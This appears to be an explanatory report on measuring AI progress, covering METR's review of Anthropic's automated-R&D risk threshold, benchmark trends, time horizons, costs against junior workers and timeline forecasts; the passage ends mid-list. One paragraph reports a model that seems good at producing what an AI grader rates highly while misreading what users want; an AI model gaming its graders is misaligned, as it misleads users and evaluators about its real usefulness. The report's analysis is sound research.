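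METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of the investigators, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

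The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold depends partly on how it treats an estimate this close to 2, and partly on whether it counts only the speed-up due to AI. It seems sensible to act when an estimate is this close to a warning threshold, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of a warning.

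METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, published in February. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much more information, at least in private.

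Anthropic published more estimates after August. Mowshowitz notes that the technical report, or system card, for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the September speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7 times, and that METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The figures rise over time, but each is based on different models, so the increase from 1.5 to 1.9 is weak evidence that the acceleration grew that quickly.

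Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

If Claude's 26% of the work took people no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual effect could be smaller, since people still supervise the 26%, or larger, since Claude also assists with the rest. The index is more useful for tracking how quickly Claude's role is changing than for estimating how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

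### Why the public frontier stayed on its line

GPT-6 Astra, the best public model in September 2026, scored 167 on the ECI, which fits Epoch AI's steady trend of 14 points a year. Four explanations could reconcile this with METR's finding. Anthropic's best models may be unreleased, its earlier progress may have been unusually slow, its index may favour certain tasks, or the company may have been catching up with competitors.

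#### Unreleased models

A company's internal models can improve faster than the public record shows, at least for a while. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in November 2025. As a rough illustration, if Anthropic had gained 26 points a year after that, its best internal model would have scored about 174 at the end of October 2026, 7 points above GPT-6 Astra.

This assumes that a point on AECI equals a point on the ECI, which is a guess. But Anthropic's earlier progress was similar on both scales, at 13.6 and 13.5 points a year.

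Even a model scoring 174 would fall within Epoch AI's prediction interval for 1 January 2027, which extends up to 176. The public data could therefore appear to follow the existing trend for several months after a real doubling inside Anthropic.

However, unreleased models account for little of the measured acceleration, since adding the newest ones raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9 times. They matter mainly as evidence that the higher rate is continuing.

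#### A slow base period

METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Epoch AI's scores suggest it was somewhat slow. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic gained 23.5 points, or about 13.5 a year. The highest score from any developer rose by about 16 points a year over almost the same period.

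If Anthropic had matched that pace in the base period, its later rate of about 26 points a year would be 1.6 times its earlier rate instead of 1.9 times. A slow base period can therefore explain part of the speed-up, but a substantial speed-up remains.

#### An index of checkable tasks

AECI mostly measures tasks whose results a program or another model can grade. METR cautions that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define (reported by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). RL is also harder to use on these tasks, so progress on them may well be slower.

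This is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's models are becoming useful twice as fast. But it barely explains the difference between AECI and the ECI, because the ECI also consists largely of checkable tasks. It would explain more only if Anthropic's internal benchmarks favoured its own models' strengths more than public benchmarks do, which outsiders can't verify.

METR also saw contrary evidence. According to its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

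#### One laboratory catching up

A company that falls behind can improve faster than the frontier until it catches up, because it knows which results are possible and can hire people and adopt methods from its competitors. Scores from Epoch AI's index show Anthropic catching up between November 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier edition of the index.

| | Anthropic's best public model | Best public model from any developer |
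|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 126.5 | 126.5 |
| November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.0 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Points a year, first period | 13.5 | 16 |
| Points a year, second period | 23 | 15 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.7, while the frontier's hardly changed. Anthropic gained 12.5 points in the second period, of which 4 closed its gap with Google and 8.5 moved the frontier forward. The acceleration is also smaller over a longer period. By September 2026 Anthropic's best public model scored 165, a gain of about 19.5 points a year since Opus 4.5, or 1.4 times the earlier rate.

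All of these ratios depend heavily on the score of Opus 4.5, because it ends one period and starts the next. If the model had scored 154.0, level with Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's rate would have been about 15.8 points a year in both periods, with no acceleration. An error of 4 points would be larger than usual for a recent model, but a smaller error would still change the ratio a lot. With a score of 152, for example, the rate would have risen from 14.7 to 19.5, a factor of 1.3.

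According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate fell from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Catching up with competitors is the best of the four explanations for why progress sped up among Anthropic's public models but not at the frontier. It is less convincing after June 2026, when Anthropic held the record. Anthropic had already passed its competitors by then, so a continued rise of 26 points a year among its internal models would need another cause. But other developers may also have stronger unreleased models, and METR has not examined them in the same way.

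### Whether the loop can keep accelerating progress

Each new model may make research faster, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, so one doubling of the pace does not necessarily lead to another. If every new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the next step takes less time only if it needs less than 1.5 times as much research.

| Research needed for each step, compared with the last | First step | Second | Third | Fourth |
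|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.8 times as much | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

AI helps equally in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. In the second, AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and in the third, it only reduces the slowdown. The public trend could therefore be straight even if AI is doing a lot of the research, because progress might have slowed without it.

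People who disagree about the loop mostly disagree about which row is closest to reality. METR was sceptical at first because research gets harder and depends on growing compute, so it thought a clear acceleration would require an extraordinary increase in something else. Mowshowitz says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's figures suggest that these forecasts were too low, at least for one company and for checkable tasks.

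Mowshowitz argues that the result was foreseeable because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He is right that their statements were evidence, and that Anthropic's own estimates were already well above those forecasts. But insiders can be mistaken about the causes, as their reports of a 12-fold gain suggest, and they benefit if their company appears to lead. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. METR's work is more informative because METR had no such interest and initially expected the opposite.

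Sceptics can still point to measures that have not improved. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He could be right about those tasks, which would still be consistent with METR's finding that AI was mainly assisting researchers. But if AI development depends on people for its hardest steps, those steps should eventually slow it down, just as the ten-day experiment could never take less than four days.

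METR found no clear sign of such a limit in the next 12 months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates inside the company had recently increased further. If these rates keep rising after the effects of hiring and catching up have faded, that would be much stronger evidence for the first row of the table than the doubling METR has measured so far.

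## Measuring the gap between AI and a junior professional

Whether a model could replace the graduate an accounting firm plans to hire next summer depends on what the firm means by "replace", and there are at least three reasonable standards. The firm can't infer the answer from faster progress at an AI developer.

The lowest standard is the task standard, which an AI meets if it can complete one assignment as well as a new graduate, given the necessary files and instructions. To meet the job standard, it would have to hold the position for months, remember what clients said months earlier, learn how the firm likes things done, and judge when to question an instruction. It meets the cost standard if using it costs the employer less than having a junior professional do the work, after accounting for supervision, checking and fixing mistakes.

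An AI can meet one standard for matching a junior professional and miss another. If it does half of a junior's tasks well and senior staff can take on the rest, a firm may stop hiring juniors even though no AI could hold the job. Conversely, an AI that could hold the job might cost more than a graduate's salary.

Ratings by experienced workers and tests built from paid work are evidence for judging the task standard. The closest evidence on the job standard comes from METR's tests of judgment and AI companies' records of what their own staff delegate to AI. Prices and hiring figures are evidence for judging the cost standard.

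Nearly all of these measures compare AI with experienced people, and a graduate would lose many of the same comparisons. Suppose a graduate's work would match an expert's 25% of the time. A model that also matched the expert 25% of the time would be doing as well as the graduate on those tasks, even though its score looks low. The gap between AI and a junior professional is therefore probably smaller than the measured gap, but the tests included no graduates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

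### Three tests built from paid work

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a broad range of office work. According to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the company started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people work largely on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker must prepare a quote in Excel that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties.

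According to Margondai and colleagues, the professionals who wrote and graded the tasks had 14 years of experience on average and graded without knowing which work came from a model. The best model of 2025 won or tied on just under half of the tasks. Margondai and colleagues estimate that models improved roughly threefold from the 2024 generation to the 2025 one. They trust this trend more than the absolute scores, partly because agreement between graders was limited.

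By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval (60% wins and 14% ties). GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have come out since, so the best models now probably score higher. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, which include an internal test labelled "DGPval v2". This appears to be a revised GDPval, and its scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

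The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 of these projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours through Upwork, and they supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Human evaluators judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

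APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI models on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model works in a simulated office with duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. Another AI model checks the answer against a list of facts. Answers aren't compared with human work, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that the model matched a banker or lawyer 30% of the time. The designers revised tasks to make them harder for AI, so scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary work in these professions.

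| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Main type of work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Finance, consulting, law |
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Human experts | Human evaluators | AI model with a checklist |
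| Early top score | just under 50% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | – |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |
| Top score, July 2026 | – | 15.8% | – |

### A sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index

The RLI has the clearest recent trend of the three. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scores 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8%. The number of projects completed by the best model, out of 240, rose from about 6 to about 38. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026. Clark and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which differs from 15.8% by less than one project.

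Better models probably account for much of the improvement, though some of it may come from better testing conditions. The first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for changes. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

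The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge agreed with people on the four earlier systems used to tune it, but it was far too lenient on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can miss poor work. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. An employer who relied on AI to check AI work could make the same mistake.

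### Why GDPval and the RLI give such different pictures

GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval's tasks at its highest ordinary thinking setting but completed only 2.5% of the RLI's projects. People compare the model's work with a professional's on both tests, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference. On both, the model also gets a clear brief and all the necessary files, and it can't ask questions.

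Project length doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though RLI projects take people four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on the RLI's longer projects, and perhaps slightly better. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or testing a video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. These projects don't fit METR's curve, on which models succeed less often as tasks take people longer.

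Freelance programming gives a similar result. *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a METR note, reports that OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid software jobs. This is surprising because price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs.

The main cause is more likely the type of work. GDPval mostly calls for text and Office files, which models produce easily. The RLI only included projects whose output an evaluator could look at or listen to, so it consists largely of visual and audio work. These projects often require a model to see what is on a screen and use a graphical program. The METR note gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. The early tests also held models back by giving them a Linux desktop, which doesn't run programs such as Photoshop.

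Neither score therefore applies to junior work in general. The work of a graduate who drafts memos and builds spreadsheets is closer to the tasks in GDPval, while a junior animator's is closer to those in the RLI. Brand and Burnham expect that as AI improves on these tests, it will become more useful for isolated tasks, and people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They don't think even a perfect score would show that AI could replace a whole job.

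The choice of tasks also affects how fast models appear to improve. According to the METR note, benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such benchmarks should rise quickly after the benchmarks are released, but models may not improve as quickly across a junior professional's whole workload.

### What experienced workers would accept

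In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much broader range of work. They took the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation and used GPT-4 to pick out those on which AI could save at least 10% of the time. This left a sample of 6,648 tasks that involve at least some text. They wrote one or two concrete examples of each task, and five of 41 language models attempted every example.

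People with experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without editing, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages include small and old models, so the best models scored higher.

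This is the strongest evidence that AI often meets the task standard on written work, since the average worker is probably a higher bar than a new graduate. But the researchers had already removed tasks on which AI offered little help. A worker reading an answer may also miss errors that would show up only when a client used it, as the AI judge missed the false bathroom picture.

#### Short and long tasks improved together

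If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, improving models can quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If success barely drops as tasks get longer, it rises gradually on tasks of every length as models improve, like a tide.

Their curve is close to flat. When the human time for a task increases tenfold, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.27. On METR's curve for GPT-5, it falls by about 1.9, or seven times as much. The difference is large for a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks:

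| Curve | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' ratings | 60% | 53% |
| METR's curve for GPT-5 | 60% | 19% |

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks.

#### A fast trend and a slow one in the same data

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They also estimate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

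Both estimates describe the same improvement. The curve is so flat that doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the log-odds, enough to offset more than five doublings in task length. The time horizon can therefore grow more than 30-fold while the share of answers a manager finds acceptable rises only from 60% to 70%.

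The ECI record and METR's time horizon both rose sharply over the same period, but the failure rate has been falling slowly. The failure rate is more useful than either measure to an employer who wants to know how often the work will be good enough.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2030 success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% at the minimum standard and 85% to 96% at the level of an average worker. They treat this as a fast scenario, because limits on computing power or slower progress in methods could slow the models' improvement.

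### Judgment, memory and learning

A junior professional who answered separate written questions acceptably wouldn't necessarily keep the job. As Lee points out, workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

METR included two tests of judgment in its November 2026 evaluation. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

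METR's own labels are more favourable. It described the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and those of models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be right if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR, for example if the bar only separates sensible proposals from bad ones. The labels suggest clear progress within a year, but two labels aren't enough to calculate a rate. Kinniment's co-author Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

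These tests measure models against experienced researchers more than against juniors. Designing an evaluation that METR would want to use is senior work, and most new graduates would fail at it too. A test closer to a junior's job would check whether the model understands what its manager wants and asks questions when it needs to.

Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what the user wanted but seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative. This is informal evidence about one model, but it suggests that a new release can score higher on benchmarks without being easier to manage.

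Memory and learning are harder to test. Margondai and colleagues note that deployed models don't learn continually as people do, because training a model on new material tends to overwrite some of what it learned before. Models' stated confidence also tends to be between 80% and 100% whether or not their answers are right, so a manager can't use it to tell which answers need checking.

Older experiments show why a long test can give a different result from a short one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. In Vending-Bench, which simulates running a small business over a long period, every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of errors and never recovered. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the time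 horizon METR measures has grown about elevenfold since GPT-5, so agents can probably keep working productively for much longer now. But that doesn't show that they learn from the work.

### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how well their agents do work that staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

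| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these records as its main evidence that benchmark time horizons are badly misleading. After raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Google published similar data for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. Horizons estimated by using ECI scores to extend METR's chart are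 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

#### The pace depends on the success rate

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check. Taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, and drawing METR's type of curve through them, gives these horizons:

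| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve is based on only two points, and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern supports Naam on reliability. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, so the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's, but the 80% horizon barely grew. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have grown at about the same rate.

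The 80% figure matters more to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it. Someone who can check results quickly, for example by running code, can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time.

#### How large the gap is for a junior

Part of the difference in level comes from whose speed is used to set the task times. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field well could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times reflect its own researchers' speed, a tenfold correction would cut the gap from 33 times to about 3.3 times, which is less than two doublings, or about six months at METR's latest pace. The remaining gap is probably larger, because ten is the top of the range.

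This correction matters especially when AI is compared with a junior professional. A new graduate also starts without knowing the company's code or customs, and might need a day for something that takes an experienced colleague an hour. METR's longer human times may therefore be fairer for this comparison. Naam's figures instead measure how far agents are from doing an expert's work unsupervised.

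#### Whether staff hand over harder work

Another reply to Naam is that people give agents harder and messier tasks as the agents improve. A fixed benchmark has the same tasks every month, but a record of real use doesn't. In this invented example, a new model is much better at both kinds of task, yet its overall success rate barely rises:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tidy tasks | 60% | 80% |
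| Success on messy tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are messy | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success | 52% | 56% |

Sorting tasks by estimated length, as OpenAI did, doesn't remove this effect, because a three-hour task can be tidy or messy. The bias could also be in the other direction if staff stop giving agents the kinds of work they keep getting wrong, since the success rate would then rise faster than ability.

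OpenAI could largely settle the matter by running old and new models on the same sample of real tasks. Until then, the reply is a good reason to doubt Naam's claim that growth is slow, but a weaker reason to doubt his claim about the present level, because a junior's job also includes messy tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

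### When AI is the cheaper choice

The RLI gives enough information for a simple calculation of cost. A client who tries the AI first and pays a freelancer whenever it fails will spend

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

on average, where *c* is the cost of the AI's attempt, *p* its chance of success and *h* the freelancer's price. This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer only if *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. RLI projects cost the original clients about $600 on average.

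| Model | Budget limit per project | Success needed to break even at the limit | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 25% | 15.8% |

By this measure, neither model saved the client money if it spent its full budget. But many attempts cost less than the limit, and Fable 5 would break even at about $95 per project. The calculation also omits the cost of checking. If the client spends $30 worth of time inspecting each result, Opus 4.8 must succeed 13% of the time to break even, instead of 8.3%. The common claim that models do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than people has the same weakness. Margondai and colleagues point out that it counts only the cost of running the model, not the work of writing the brief, checking the result and putting it to use.

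OpenAI's figures show that AI can be valuable to an employer even when it is expensive. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at public prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's true costs are presumably lower, but few firms would spend that much to replace a graduate. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were experienced staff who direct agents, so their answers mainly show that agents make such staff more productive. That could reduce the need for juniors or make it worthwhile to hire more people.

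Hiring data should eventually show which effect is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. We would expect a gap like this if employers already find AI cheaper than a junior.

The gap has other possible explanations, though. Many of the exposed jobs are in software and related fields, so a slump in technology hiring would hit the same young people. Employers may also hold back on hiring before AI can do the work because they expect it to improve. As the study's title says, there has been no widespread displacement, and Margondai and colleagues find that labour-market data so far barely show a shift in human work towards specifying and checking. Even if AI did cause the whole gap, that would show that some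 employers can manage with fewer juniors, which could happen long before an AI could hold a junior's job.

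## From a rate of progress to a date

To estimate from these measures when AI could do a junior professional's job, forecasters pick a target, work out how far the best models are from it, and assume that progress continues at a measured rate.

### Doublings and halvings

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, the time it takes to reach a target is

time = log₂(target / current level) × doubling time

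Suppose the target is a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, so it would have to grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take about 20 months from the model's release in September 2026, or until May 2028. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would take about 40 months, or until the start of 2030.

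Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon may be a better starting point. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours requires nine doublings, which would take 32 months at the faster pace and 63 months at the slower one. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2028 or mid-2031.

Measuring progress by failure rate gives a very different answer to the same question. In the study where experienced workers rated AI answers, the best models failed on about 30% of tasks in the third quarter of 2025. Getting down to 5% takes 2.6 halvings. At the study's pace of one halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, that would take 5.7 to 7.2 years, so the best models would reach 5% between spring 2031 and late 2032.

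### Why the dates are years apart

The main reason is that longer time horizons improve reliability much more on METR's tasks than on the tasks the workers rated. Raising a success rate from 70% to 95% adds 2.1 to the log-odds of success. How many doublings of the horizon that takes depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

| | METR's curve for GPT-5 | Workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
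| Log-odds gained per doubling of the horizon | 0.565 | 0.08 |
| Doublings needed to go from 70% to 95% | 3.7 | 26 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| Time needed | 13 months | 5.8 years |

The workers' ratings have the shorter doubling time but give the later date, so which curve better describes a junior's work probably matters more than the exact doubling time.

The later date also applies to shorter tasks. An AI that failed only 5% of 90-minute assignments might still be unable to run a year-long project.

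#### The reliability an employer requires

The 5% target is arbitrary, and the date depends heavily on it. An employer who could accept a 15% failure rate would need only one halving, which comes between late 2027 and mid-2028, while one who needed 1% would have to wait until the second half of the 2030s.

Time horizons have the same problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AIs would have 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon were 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon 16 hours, they would be seven doublings apart, or about two years at METR's latest pace. A firm that can test the work automatically could start using the AI about two years before a firm that can't.

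#### Work that is messier than the test

Witkin quotes METR's list of several ways its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, and none involves dealing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. A junior professional has to handle the difficulties that these tasks mostly lack, so a horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could do a year of office work.

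Starting from performance on real work gives a later date. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours would take almost 13 more doublings, or just under four years at 3.6 months per doubling.

Naam points out that exponential growth closes even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings, or two years at that pace. So a lower starting point delays the date by a limited amount if real work improves as fast as the benchmark. If real work improves more slowly, the delay can be far longer. OpenAI's figures for March and October 2026 imply a doubling time of about 19 months at 80% success, and at that rate the same 13 doublings would take 20 years. That rate is too uncertain to forecast from, but it shows how much the date depends on whether real work keeps pace with the benchmark.

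#### A constant rate

All these calculations assume a constant rate. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon goes from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 16 months instead of 20. If each one takes 10% longer than the last, the same increase takes about 26 months.

The assumption matters more when the target is further away. With the same changes, the 13 doublings from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours would take about 27 and 87 months, compared with 46 at a constant rate. If progress follows an S-curve, the horizon may level off before it reaches the target.

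### Combining the uncertainties

The starting point is uncertain too. Todd uses Anthropic's capability index to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Errors in the human completion times could also make METR's figures too high. These errors flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon for the best models and lower the 80% horizon. In an analysis of its earlier task suite, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could reduce leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as large as 60% or none at all.

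The table applies those cuts to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. The fastest doubling time is 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024, and the slowest is seven months, its original estimate. The targets range from a quarter of a working year to three years. The last column changes one row at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case | Time needed if only this row changes |
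|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, September 2026 | 40 hours | 28 hours | 16 hours | 20 to 25 months |
| Target | 500 hours | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 15 to 28 months |
| Doubling time | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 7 months | 18 to 43 months |
| Doublings needed | 3.6 | 6.2 | 8.6 | |
| Time needed | 11 months | 22 months | 60 months | |
| Date | July 2027 | July 2028 | August 2031 | |

The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the whole gap between the starting point and the target. Being wrong by a factor of two about either of those matters less, because it adds or removes only one doubling.

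The three errors are partly linked. For example, overestimating GPT-6 Astra's horizon makes models look both closer to the target and as if they are improving faster. If its true horizon is 28 hours and GPT-5's is still 214 minutes, the horizon has doubled every 4.3 months between them, instead of every 3.7, and the middle case would take about four months longer. If the errors were independent, they would be unlikely to all go the same way, and the fast and slow cases would be too extreme.

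The right target is a matter of judgment. A junior's individual assignments rarely last a year, so 2,000 hours may be too strict. Reaching a horizon of one working month would require only about two more doublings, which would take about seven months. But Marcus notes that a software engineer may have to oversee projects lasting months or years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, ran into the same difficulty. It originally used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness of this method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

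They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup, so that zero means no help, and assume that the result doubles at a steady pace. If AI makes engineers three times as fast, the result is 2. After three doublings it is 16, which means engineers are 17 times as fast. This measure is more clearly connected to real work, but its current value comes largely from people's guesses about their own speed.

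### What current forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) in November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. The update forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues expect the first in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance of the second before 2028.

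They reached these dates in several ways:

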